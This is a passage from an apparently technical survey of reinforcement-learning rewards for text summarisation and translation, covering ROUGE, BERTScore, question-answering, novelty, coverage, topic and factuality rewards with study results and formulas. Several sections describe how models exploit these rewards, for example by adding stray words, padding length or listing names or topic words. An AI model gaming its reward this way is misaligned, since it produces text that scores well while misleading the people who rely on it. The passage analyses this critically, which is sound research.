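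The stray words at the end probably appear because loosely relevant additions can raise $F_1$. At a ROUGE-1 score of 0.50, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than a one in four chance of matching, as common words such as "in" often do. With ROUGE-L the word also has to fit the order of the reference, but the calculation is much the same, and neither metric penalises broken grammar in itself.

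Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

### How the mixed loss restored fluency

The mixed version minimised

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{ML}},$$

where $L_{\text{ML}}$ is the next-word loss and $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the self-critical loss, which weights the words of a sampled summary by how far its ROUGE score exceeds the greedy summary's.

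The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, which leaves a weight of 0.0016 for the next-word loss. That loss has more influence than these weights alone would give it, because the reward term is also multiplied by the difference in ROUGE between a sampled summary and the greedy one. If ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 and a sample beats the greedy summary by 0.02, its words get a weight of about 0.02, roughly twelve times the weight on the next-word loss. The reward term also changes sign from sample to sample, so much of it cancels, while the next-word term always moves the model towards text that a person wrote.

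The next-word loss penalises the mistake that the reward-only model made. The reference for the Button article continues "Lewis Hamilton has" with "out-qualified". If a model has learned to put a full stop after "has" and gives "out-qualified" a probability of only 0.01, its next-word loss at that position is $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6. For a model that gives the word a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.7. The fragment may gain a little ROUGE, but it now also raises the loss. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) similarly suggests that a model trained on ROUGE alone may lose what next-word training had taught it about language.

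The mixed loss acts like a KL penalty, except that it keeps the policy close to the reference summaries rather than to the starting model. It kept a little over half of the ROUGE-1 gain on CNN/Daily Mail and nearly all of it on a dataset of New York Times articles.

The mixed model's summaries could still be wrong. Its summary of the Button article is in complete sentences, but one of them calls Button a "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense. The mixed model's advantage over plain next-word training was also modest, at 0.28 points for readability and 0.31 for relevance, and the paper gives no margins of error. The large drop from training on the reward alone is much firmer evidence than the small rise from mixed training.

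Earlier networks of this kind tended to repeat themselves, so the researchers barred their models from writing any three-word sequence twice in a summary. This part of the repair was separate from the training objective, so the models didn't have to learn it from a reward.

### Choosing sentences to copy

An extractive system picks whole sentences from the article, so it can't write "Lewis Hamilton has" and stop. Three projects in 2018 used ROUGE to train such systems to choose sentences.

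Supervised training fits extractive summarisation badly because the datasets contain summaries but don't label which sentences to copy. Researchers usually label the sentences that match the reference summary, then train the model as though only those were correct. This choice can be arbitrary. In *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) describe a CNN article about a mosquito-borne virus for which at least 16 different selections of sentences had an average ROUGE score of 50 or more. Training with a reward can give the model credit for any of these selections.

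Their system, Refresh, sampled only from a small set of candidate summaries for each article during training. To build this set, the researchers took the ten sentences with the highest individual scores, formed every combination of up to three or four, and kept the few with the highest average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Training was therefore closer to showing the model several good answers than to letting it learn by trial and error.

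Five people ranked summaries of 20 articles by informativeness and fluency. They put Refresh first 35 per cent of the time and the human-written highlights first 39 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. See and colleagues' 2017 abstractive system came first 14 per cent of the time, and the article's opening sentences 11 per cent. In a second test, people tried to answer 71 questions using only a summary. They got 66 per cent right with Refresh, 36 per cent with the opening sentences and 29 per cent with the abstractive system. The three had almost the same ROUGE-1 scores, at 40.0, 39.6 and 39.5 respectively.

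Of these early ROUGE-trained summarisers, Refresh had the most favourable results in human tests. But the tests don't show how much the ROUGE reward contributed, because they included no version of Refresh trained without it. The questions were also based on the human-written highlights, which favours a system that has learned to match such highlights.

In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) used ROUGE to train only one of their system's two networks, the extractor, which chooses sentences. The other network, the abstractor, shortens and rewords each chosen sentence. It was trained on the next-word loss and then kept fixed so that the reward could not damage its language. For each sentence it chose, the extractor received the ROUGE-L score of the reworded version against the corresponding sentence of the reference. Sentences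 beyond the length of the reference received no reward. When the extractor chose to stop, it received the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary.

Here the researchers did compare the same system with and without the reward, but only on automatic metrics. With the reward, ROUGE-1 rose from 38.38 to 40.04, and METEOR, which the system was not trained on, rose from 19.39 to 21.00. When they left out the abstractor and copied sentences unchanged, ROUGE-1 rose but METEOR fell slightly, from 22.81 to 22.35.

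In the human test, three people judged each of 100 pairs of summaries, one from the full system and one from the system of See and colleagues. They preferred the full system's summary for relevance 137 times and the other 120 times, with 43 ties. For readability, the count was 133 to 128, with 39 ties. This is roughly what the design would lead one to expect, since the reward was not used to train the writing.

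Protecting the language did not prevent repetition. Böhm and colleagues later trained the same system's extractor once on ROUGE-L and once on a reward learned from human ratings. Of the 20 article summaries they examined from each version, six contained redundant sentences with ROUGE-L and two with the learned reward. Scoring each sentence separately may have contributed, because two extracted sentences can match different parts of the reference while telling the reader much the same thing.

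Dong, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *BanditSum*, scored the whole selection of sentences instead. Their model gives every sentence in the article a number and draws three sentences at random, favouring those with high numbers. The reward is the average of the summary's three ROUGE scores. An article of 30 sentences has only 24,360 ordered choices of three, compared with $10^{40}$ possible strings of ten words, so BanditSum could start from random settings without supervised training.

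Five volunteers compared its summaries of 57 Daily Mail articles with those of SummaRuNNer, an extractive system trained on sentence labels. They ranked the two summaries of each article first and second, so an average rank closer to 1 is better.

| Quality ranked | BanditSum | SummaRuNNer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Coverage | 1.54 | 1.46 |
| Lack of redundancy | 1.30 | 1.70 |

The volunteers preferred BanditSum to SummaRuNNer overall about two thirds of the time, apparently mainly because it repeated itself less. The reward has no term for redundancy, but a sentence that repeats another adds length and few new matches, so it tends to lower $F_1$ when the score covers the whole summary. BanditSum was slightly behind on coverage, the quality closest to what ROUGE measures. In a smaller comparison with Refresh, it was further behind on coverage, at 1.58 to 1.34, and almost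 level overall. SummaRuNNer also differs from BanditSum in how it selects sentences, so the volunteers' preference is better evidence for the complete system than for ROUGE as a reward.

Refresh and BanditSum both used all three ROUGE scores in their rewards. *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) justifies a similar combination on the grounds that training on one version of ROUGE may not raise scores on the others.

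### Did the reward cause the gains?

A model that improves after reward training may have improved for reasons other than the reward, such as the additional training or training on its own output. One way to check is to repeat the training with a reward that carries no information.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, compared two rewards for German–English translation. Training with a BLEU-based reward raised the BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73, while training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, raised it to 30.72.

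This is surprising, because the algebra that makes a baseline harmless also gives a constant reward an expected gradient of zero. Choshen and colleagues proposed that the gain came from what they called the peakiness effect, in which training makes the model's likeliest words likelier still. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and either choice earns 1. Drawing the likely word raises its underlying score by 0.1 times the step size. Drawing the unlikely word lowers the likely one's score by 0.9 times the step size. The average change is

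$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

But nine draws in ten favour the word that was already more likely. A translation model sees any exact context only a few times in training, so in most contexts the rare correction never happens and the distribution sharpens. Earlier research had found that sharpening a text generator's distribution can raise its scores.

Choshen and colleagues also simulated how far a useful reward could move a word up the model's ranking. The reward was 2 for the best word, 1 for each of the model's ten initial favourites and 0 for every other word. After 100,000 steps, REINFORCE ranked the best word first only if it had started second. In their real translation model, the right word ranked fourth or lower in about half of the contexts where the model's first choice was wrong. They inferred that reward training mostly decides between words that the model already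 favours and rates almost equally.

Other evidence on translation was mixed. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, reported a record result on a Chinese–English test with the help of reward training. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, described such gains as hard to obtain over stronger systems.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) repeated the constant-reward test twice, once with a model already trained on the translated talks that supplied the rewards, and once with a model that had trained on different material and had to adapt. The table gives BLEU scores. The last row is for minimum risk training, a related method that compares several sampled translations of each sentence (five here).

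| Training | Familiar material | New material |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training with BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |

No method gained much on familiar material, and from that case alone one could easily conclude that the reward hardly matters. On new material, the informative rewards added 2 to 7 points, while the constant reward added nothing. The constant reward also sharpened the model's distribution the most there, so sharpening alone can't explain the gains.

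The two studies still conflict on some points. Subtracting a baseline from the reward stopped the model from learning at all in Choshen and colleagues' study, but nearly doubled the gain on new material in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's. The constant reward helped in one study but not in the other, even on familiar material. Differences in data and training settings may explain these conflicts. Both studies measured success in BLEU, so they can help show whether a reward guides what a model learns, but not whether its translations get better.

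None of the summarisation studies included a constant reward, but some changed the reward while keeping the rest of the method, and the content of the reward evidently shaped the text, including its faults. Ranzato and colleagues trained headline models on ROUGE-2 and on BLEU, and each model scored best on its own metric, which peakiness does not explain. When Paulus and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with ROUGE-2, the typical fault changed from fragments near the end to summaries that ran on until the length limit cut them off.

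## What did rewards for saliency, meaning and redundancy add?

ROUGE gives every matching word the same credit, does not count synonyms as matches and can give a high score to a summary that repeats itself. From 2018, researchers designed rewards to correct such faults, often adding them to ROUGE instead of replacing it. The new rewards generally improved the quality they measured, and often other automatic scores as well. There is less evidence that readers benefited, because only two of the studies below, one on similarity of meaning and one on question answering, had people judge the new summaries alongside those of a model trained on ROUGE. The new summaries did better in both studies, though other differences between the models may explain part of the result.

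### Giving important words more weight

If the reference is "the court rejected the appeal on Monday", a summary earns as much ROUGE-1 for "on" as for "appeal". Pasunuru and Bansal tried to correct this with a reward called ROUGESal. They first trained a small network to predict which words in a sentence are salient, or important enough to keep. The training data came from SQuAD, in which people had marked the answers to questions in Wikipedia passages. They treated these answers, which average about three words, as the salient parts.

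The network gives each word $w$ a weight $\eta(w)$, and ROUGESal is ROUGE-L with these weights in place of word counts. If $M$ is the set of matched words, $y$ the summary and $y^*$ the reference, then

$$P = \frac{\sum_{w \in M} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in y} \eta(w)}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{w \in M} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w \in y^*} \eta(w)}.$$

Suppose the network gives "Monday" a weight of 0.4, "court" and "judges" 0.3, "appeal" 0.2, each verb 0.1 and every other word 0.02. The false summary, "the court accepted the appeal on Monday", then scores 0.91, up from 0.86 under ordinary ROUGE-L. The true summary, "judges turned down the appeal", drops from 0.33 to 0.26. These weights are invented, but low weights for verbs are likely because answers in SQuAD are mostly names, dates and noun phrases. So a model could raise this reward by naming the right people and dates, even if it got the events wrong.

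The saliency network also measured saliency only roughly. It identified the marked answer only 16.87 per cent of the time, although the task is hard because the network doesn't see the question.

The second reward, Entail, was meant to discourage contradictory or unrelated statements. A classifier estimates the probability that the reference summary, used as the premise, implies each of the $k$ sentences in the generated summary. Pasunuru and Bansal reasoned that the article supports the reference and therefore supports whatever the reference implies. They also tried the whole article as the premise, but this worked less well, probably because the classifier had not been trained on such long texts. With the reference as the premise, a true statement earns little reward if the reference leaves it out.

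Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so the researchers multiplied the average probability by a ratio of lengths:

$$\text{Entail} = \frac{|y|}{|y^*|} \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i.$$

Multiplying the average probability by the ratio of summary length to reference length stops the reward from favoring short summaries, but makes it favor long ones because the ratio has no upper limit. With a 50-word reference, a 25-word summary with an average probability of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.45, while a 75-word summary with an average of 0.6 gets 0.90.

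The table gives the results on CNN/Daily Mail. All the reward-trained models also kept some next-word training.

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entail | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
| ROUGESal | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE-L and Entail | 40.37 | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| ROUGESal and Entail | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

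Training on ROUGESal produced a higher ROUGE-L score than training on ROUGE-L itself. This is odd, but the training settings may partly explain it. The next-word loss had a weight of 0.0015 alongside ROUGE-L but only 0.0005 alongside ROUGESal, so it constrained the model less when ROUGESal was the reward. Entail had the highest METEOR score but almost no gain in ROUGE-1. Longer summaries could explain this, because METEOR favours recall.

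Pasunuru and Bansal also measured the qualities they were aiming for. CNN/Daily Mail comes with fill-in-the-blank questions, whose answers give a measure of salient content that doesn't depend on the saliency network. The summaries contained 59.36 per cent of these answers after next-word training, 60.67 per cent with the ROUGE reward and 64.66 per cent with ROUGESal. This is good evidence that ROUGESal changed what the model selected. The evidence for Entail is weaker, because ordinary ROUGE produced more than half of the gain on its own. The average entailment score rose from 27.21 to 28.23 per cent with the ROUGE reward and to 28.98 per cent with Entail.

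The combined rewards had a larger advantage when the researchers applied the models to news articles from the 2002 DUC competition without further training. ROUGE-1 was 35.50 with no reward, 35.97 with the ROUGE reward and 38.95 with the ROUGESal and Entail rewards together.

In the human test, people read summaries of 100 articles and compared those from the model trained on both new rewards with those from See and colleagues' 2017 system. They preferred the new model 55 times to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability, with the rest undecided. The test did not include the ROUGE-trained model, so it doesn't show whether readers would notice what the new rewards added. Chen and Bansal's system, whose reward was plain ROUGE, had also beaten See and colleagues' system, though by a narrower margin.

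### Comparing meanings instead of words

ROUGESal still needs exact matches. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a metric that gives partial credit for similar meanings. It uses BERT, a neural network that turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the reference words have vectors $u_i$ and the summary words have vectors $v_j$, then

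$$R = \frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_i \max_j \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_j \max_i \cos(u_i, v_j).$$

Recall pairs each reference word with its closest match in the summary, and precision pairs each summary word with its closest match in the reference. The final score is $F_1$, as before.

Zhang and colleagues use the reference "people like foreign cars" to illustrate the need to compare meaning as well as exact wording. BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore can match "consumers" with "people" and "imported" with "foreign".

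The same tolerance can give a false statement a high score. Words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are often close. If "accepted" and "rejected" have a similarity of 0.8 and the other six words match almost perfectly, the false court summary scores about 0.97, higher than its ROUGE score.

BERTScore was first tested on translations and image captions. For systems translating German into English, its correlation with human ratings was 0.999, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. For Turkish into English, where there were only five systems to rank, its correlation was 0.499, compared with 0.657 for BLEU.

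*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2019) used BERTScore as the reward in self-critical training. The table gives its results on CNN/Daily Mail. The last column shows the percentage of five-word sequences that were repeats, which the paper reports for only some models.

| Training | BERTScore | ROUGE-L | Repeated sequences |
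|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 62.77 | 29.46 | – |
| ROUGE-L only | 60.11 | 33.89 | – |
| ROUGE-L and next-word | 61.38 | 33.07 | 66.82 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-L | 65.01 | 33.61 | 50.41 |
| BERTScore and next-word | 66.64 | 31.28 | 25.98 |
| BERTScore only | 66.93 | 30.96 | 22.03 |

Training on ROUGE-L lowered BERTScore, but training on BERTScore raised both metrics. People then compared summaries of 500 randomly chosen items, one produced by training on BERTScore alone and the other by the mixture of ROUGE-L and next-word training. On CNN/Daily Mail, they found the BERTScore summaries more relevant 48.7 per cent of the time and less relevant 38.5 per cent of the time. They found them more fluent 54.0 per cent of the time and less fluent 31.7 per cent of the time. People also preferred the BERTScore summaries on Gigaword, a dataset of single-sentence summaries.

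This test is unusually informative because it compares the new reward directly with ROUGE. It also shows that a reward can keep text fairly fluent without next-word training, which ROUGE-L had failed to do for Paulus and colleagues. However, Li and colleagues left out the rule that Paulus and colleagues had used against repeated three-word sequences, to see what training alone produced. Two thirds of the five-word sequences from the ROUGE-trained model were repeats. The rule would have removed all of them, since a repeated five-word sequence contains a repeated three-word sequence. Readers may therefore have preferred the BERTScore summaries partly because they were less repetitive, and it is unknown whether they would still prefer them with the rule in place.

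The reason BERTScore reduced repetition is also unclear. Unlike ROUGE, BERTScore doesn't limit how often a reference word can match, so a second copy of a good phrase can match the same words again and keep precision high. The penalty must come from the context, because a repeated word changes the vectors around it. In one headline, repeating "euro" lowered the score only from 96.63 to 95.05. The averages suggest that such small penalties were often enough, but under this formula a policy could still repeat phrases while losing little score. The search for similar words also produced some clumsy wording, such as "wins victory".

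### Asking what a reader could learn

Another approach is to reward a summary for helping someone answer questions about the article. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) made a question from each sentence of the reference summary by replacing a word with a blank. Arumae and Liu (2019) extended this approach in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*. Their model highlights words and short phrases in the article, and a second network tries to fill in the blanks using only the highlighted text.

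For a summary with $K$ questions $q_k$ and correct answers $a_k$, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(a_k \mid y, q_k) + \gamma\, O(y) - \alpha\, B(y) - \beta\, |s(y) - 0.15|.$$

$O$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary. $B$ counts how often the highlighting starts or stops, which discourages the model from highlighting scattered words. The last term keeps $s$, the share of the article that the model highlights, near 15 per cent. The researchers tuned the three weights on a development set.

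Reward training with questions about names raised ROUGE-1 on CNN articles from 16.38 to 27.38. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the questions, because the reward also included word overlap and the model that scored 16.38 had no reward training.

Arumae and Liu also tested whether the highlighting helped people. Workers answered fill-in-the-blank questions about 80 articles, split evenly among four kinds of summary. They got 62.3 per cent right with the reward-trained highlights, 53.7 per cent with highlights from the model before reward training, 52.3 per cent with See and colleagues' summaries, and 87.3 per cent with human-written summaries. People could therefore use what the model had learned, at least for the kind of question it had trained on. The gain of about nine points from reward training is uncertain, because each kind of summary covered only about 20 articles and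 some sets may have been easier than others. The workers rated the reward-trained highlights and See and colleagues' summaries equally informative, at 2.14 out of 5.

A summary can earn much of the reward without containing the answers, because the answering network can often guess them. In Arumae and Liu's tests, when the blank was a sentence's main verb, the network answered 34.9 per cent of new questions correctly without any text and 44.9 per cent with a summary made of words from the reference. Names were harder to guess, with 15.8 per cent correct without text, compared with 54.0 per cent when the network had the summary. But on the training articles, where the reward is used, the network filled in 61.0 per cent of names without any text, presumably because it had memorised many of them.

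In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, Scialom and colleagues generated the questions from the article instead, so the question-answering part of the reward needs no reference. Their program blanks out each name in the article and has a BERT model fill in the blank using the summary. It records how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one and the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On the summaries that people had rated for Paulus and colleagues, this probability correlated at 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L.

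The researchers combined both measures with ROUGE-L in a weighted sum. They tried equal weights and also weights fitted to the human ratings (0.86 for ROUGE-L, 2.27 for the probability and 0.64 for the answer overlap). Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 new articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word only | 42.24 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
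| With ROUGE-L reward | 45.62 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| With question answering, equal weights | 43.36 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| With question answering, fitted weights | 42.71 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus test articles | 42.74 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human reference | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The ROUGE reward again produced the highest ROUGE score and the least readable text. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the question-answering models were trained with half the weight on the next-word loss, whereas the ROUGE model appears to have followed Paulus and colleagues, who gave that loss much less weight. The extra next-word training may account for much of the difference in readability.

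Relevance rose from 5.82 to 6.21 with almost no loss of readability, which is better evidence for the new reward. The last model did even better after training partly on the articles it would later summarise, without seeing their reference summaries. A user with a fixed collection of documents could do the same.

This reward can probably be exploited too. A name mentioned once in passing produces a question just as the main character's name does, so a summary might score higher by including as many names as possible. The BERT model must be able to interpret the summary, but that is a much lower standard than good writing.

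### Rewarding new wording

Summarisers trained on CNN/Daily Mail copy heavily, and training on ROUGE can make this worse. Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, added a reward for phrases that do not occur in the article. If $G(y)$ is the set of three-word sequences in the summary and $G(x)$ the set in the article, the novelty reward is

$$\frac{|G(y) \setminus G(x)|}{|G(y)|} \cdot \frac{|y|}{|y^*|}.$$

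The fraction is the share of the summary's sequences that are new. The length ratio stops the model from earning a high share with a very short summary. As with Entail, the ratio has no upper limit. The total reward was 0.9 times ROUGE-L plus 0.1 times novelty. The model had an additional language network to help it phrase sentences.

On the validation articles, 26.06 per cent of this model's three-word sequences were new after next-word training. The ROUGE reward reduced this to 19.78 per cent. Adding the novelty reward raised it to 37.31 per cent and lowered ROUGE-1 only from 41.06 to 40.72. In the human-written summaries of the test articles, about 70 per cent of three-word sequences were new.

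Five people gave 100 of the new summaries an average of 6.35 out of 10 for readability and 6.63 for relevance. See and colleagues' system, which copies far more, got 6.76 and 6.73. The difference in relevance is within the margin of error, but the new summaries seem to have been slightly harder to read. As with ROUGESal, the human test did not include the same model trained on ROUGE alone.

Novelty is easy to fake because the formula credits any sequence missing from the article, including nonsense and false claims. Kryściński and colleagues demonstrated this by inserting random words into an ordinary model's summaries, which raised the share of new three-word sequences from 25.35 to 26.45 per cent and lowered ROUGE-1 from 39.21 to 38.62. Including ROUGE-L in the combined reward discourages such insertions, but novelty on its own is a weak indicator of quality. Scialom and colleagues found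 that it correlated slightly negatively with human ratings of both readability and relevance.

### Keeping repetition out

Kryściński and colleagues used a ban on repeated three-word sequences, rather than a reward, to prevent repetition. Paulus and colleagues used the same ban. Pasunuru and Bansal also worked outside the reward, but they used a part of the network that tracks which passages of the article the network has already used and discourages it from returning to them.

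Unlike a reward, a ban on repeated phrases works from the first summary without training, and the model cannot break it to score higher on something else. But it is a blunt rule that stops a summary from naming the "Bank of England" twice yet allows two sentences that give the same news in different words.

Repetition of content matters more when a system summarises several articles about one event, since each article reports the main facts. A long-established remedy is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998. The system chooses sentences one at a time and gives each candidate $s$ the score

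$$\lambda\, S(s, D) - (1-\lambda) \max_{e \in E} R(s, e),$$

where $S$ measures the candidate's similarity to the whole set of documents $D$, and $R$ its similarity to each sentence in $E$, the ones already chosen. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6. A candidate with a similarity of 0.8 to the documents and 0.9 to a chosen sentence scores $0.48 - 0.36 = 0.12$. A less central candidate, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.1, scores $0.30 - 0.04 = 0.26$, so the system picks it instead.

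Mao, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-document Summarization with Maximal Marginal Relevance-guided Reinforcement Learning*, used this score to guide the policy and kept ROUGE as the reward. The network gave more attention to sentences with high MMR scores but could still choose others. The table gives ROUGE-1 on two small collections from summarisation competitions.

| Method | DUC 2004 | TAC 2011 |
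|---|---|---|
| ROUGE reward alone | 35.93 | 37.13 |
| MMR alone | 37.90 | 38.53 |
| ROUGE reward guided by MMR | 38.56 | 39.65 |

The MMR rule, which involves no training, beat the model trained on ROUGE. On DUC 2004, the unguided model earned a higher reward in training than the guided one but did worse on new articles. There were only 30 sets of documents to learn from, and the unguided model evidently overfitted them. The guidance helped by ruling out poor choices that the model could not learn to avoid from so little data.

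This comparison used ROUGE as both the reward and the only measure of quality, so it doesn't show that readers would find the summaries less repetitive. MMR measured similarity mainly by shared words, giving rare words more weight, so it could miss repetition that was worded differently. Neural measures of similarity helped only slightly and needed careful tuning. *PoBRL* (2021) also builds on MMR, but treats importance and redundancy as two separate learning problems.

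### Drawing on every document

A summary can avoid repetition and still take everything from one article. Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2022), in *A Multi-Document Coverage Reward for RELAXed Multi-Document Summarization*, rewarded summaries for drawing evenly on all the articles in a set. For each article, their program calculates coverage, the share of the summary's words that belong to phrases it shares with that article. It then divides the mean coverage by the standard deviation across articles. Call the result $c(y)$ for the generated summary and $c(y^*)$ for the reference. The reward is

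$$\text{ROUGE-L} + \beta\, \frac{c(y) - c(y^*)}{c(y)} \cdot \frac{|y|}{|y^*|},$$

with $\beta$ set to 1. The length ratio is there to keep very short summaries from earning high coverage scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes evenness count for far more than the amount of coverage. Suppose one summary has coverage of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for three articles, giving a $c(y)$ of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Another has coverage of only 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21, but its $c(y)$ is about 35. If the reference also has a value of 5 and all three texts are equally long, the first summary gets 0 from the coverage term and the second gets 0.86. A policy could exploit this by copying a few phrases equally from every article.

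This does not seem to have happened in the experiments. Coverage rose for nearly all positions in the set, and its standard deviation fell from between 0.08 and 0.09 to about 0.05. Adding the coverage term to the ROUGE reward raised METEOR from 29.98 to 30.53 on the Multi-News dataset and from 30.57 to 32.21 on a second dataset. METEOR was not part of the reward, so these gains are not just the result of the model fitting its own target. ROUGE-L hardly changed on Multi-News and fell from 33.13 to 32.37 on the second dataset. There was no human evaluation.

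The gains also depended on the training method. The researchers used RELAX, which estimates the gradient with less noise than REINFORCE. With plain REINFORCE, the model with the coverage term scored below the next-word baseline on Multi-News by every metric reported. Even with RELAX, average ROUGE on the validation articles peaked at 30.09 after 1,000 training examples and fell to 29.80 after 2,000, just below its starting point of 29.84.

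### Matching topics

A more recent reward, which needs no reference summary, compares topics, so a summary can cover an article without copying its phrases. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to list the main topics of each source document and of the generated summary. A second network turns each topic into a vector. The reward works much like BERTScore, with topics in place of words. Coverage is the average similarity between each document topic and its closest summary topic, and precision is the average similarity between each summary topic and its closest document topic. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, averaged over the documents.

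A second reward controls length. It equals $e^{-|L_0 - L|/L_0}$, where $L$ is the summary's length and $L_0$ is the desired length, so it is 1 at the desired length and about 0.37 at twice that length. In early trials without close length control, summaries grew to as much as five times the target.

The researchers used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on these rewards. Its ROUGE-1 score on Multi-News rose from 27.22 to 39.62, slightly above the 37.09 of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. The reward did not include ROUGE, so the gain carried over to another metric, but some of it probably came from better control of length. The same model reached 33.07 when trained with the length reward and a general reward model of human preferences. The researchers did not train a model on the length reward alone, so it is uncertain how much of the gain was due to topics.

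Ordinary next-word training on the references scored higher on ROUGE-1 than topic training, at 43.24, and training on ROUGE and topics together reached 43.51. But when GPT-4.1, a large language model, compared pairs of summaries for 100 examples, it chose the topic-trained model's summary over the next-word model's by 64 to 36, and by 57 to 43 when the researchers reversed the order of presentation. On a dataset of scientific papers, it chose the untrained model's summaries over the next-word model's by 71 to 29 and 89 to 11 in the two orders, although the next-word model had a much higher ROUGE-1 score.

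A language model made these comparisons because reading several long documents for every summary would have been too much work for people. The comparisons left out the model trained on ROUGE alone, so they don't show how readers, or even GPT-4.1, would rate that model against the one trained with the topic reward.

An obvious way to exploit the topic reward is to list topic words without saying anything about them. Two of the researchers read 200 summaries looking for this pattern and did not find it. They thought the length reward might have helped, since it discourages a model from repeating a rewarded word indefinitely. But a summary of the right length could still mention every topic and get the facts about them wrong.

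## Can a reward make generated text factual?

A reward can reduce the share of unsupported statements in generated text, and human judges confirmed such reductions in three of the studies below. But a model can also reduce that share by copying the source, saying less or staying vague, and most rewards for accuracy encourage at least one of these.

### Why word overlap misses factual errors

A factual error is often a single wrong word, which is why the false court summary scored so well on ROUGE. The penalty is even smaller in longer texts. If a summary and its reference each have 53 words and 21 of them match, replacing one matching name with a wrong one lowers ROUGE-1 only from 0.396 to 0.377.

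*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist's summary begins "pneumothorax is seen", meaning air has leaked into the space around a lung. A summary that begins "no pneumothorax is observed" and otherwise follows the radiologist's wording has a ROUGE-L score of 0.77, while a correct but wordier summary scores 0.44.

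"Factual" can mean consistent with the source, so that the source supports everything in the text, or it can mean true of the world. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. The researchers accepted that O'Malley had held the post but treated the phrase as an error because the article didn't mention it. Conversely, a summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is consistent but false.

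### Matching clinical facts

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to summarise the findings in radiology reports. They used an existing program that applies grammatical rules to identify which conditions a summary reports as present, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. They run it on both the generated summary and the radiologist's, and the reward is the share of conditions on which the two agree. Omitting a condition lowers the reward as much as inventing one, so the model can't raise its reward simply by mentioning fewer conditions.

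The researchers used about 90,000 training reports from Stanford's hospital and 84,000 from Rhode Island Hospital. They trained every version partly on next-word prediction. Factual $F_1$ measures how well a model's summaries identify each condition, averaged over conditions.

| Training | ROUGE-L, Stanford | Factual $F_1$, Stanford | ROUGE-L, Rhode Island | Factual $F_1$, Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|---|---|
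| Next-word only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| With ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| With fact reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| With both | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The fact reward produced the most accurate summaries, but on the Stanford reports the ROUGE reward alone achieved 7.3 of the 10 points gained. This may partly be because next-word training had led the model to favour safe, common phrases. With next-word training alone, the model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34 per cent of its Stanford summaries, compared with 17 per cent for radiologists and 24 per cent for the model trained on both rewards. Such a phrase matches few words of a detailed reference, so the ROUGE reward also discourages it.

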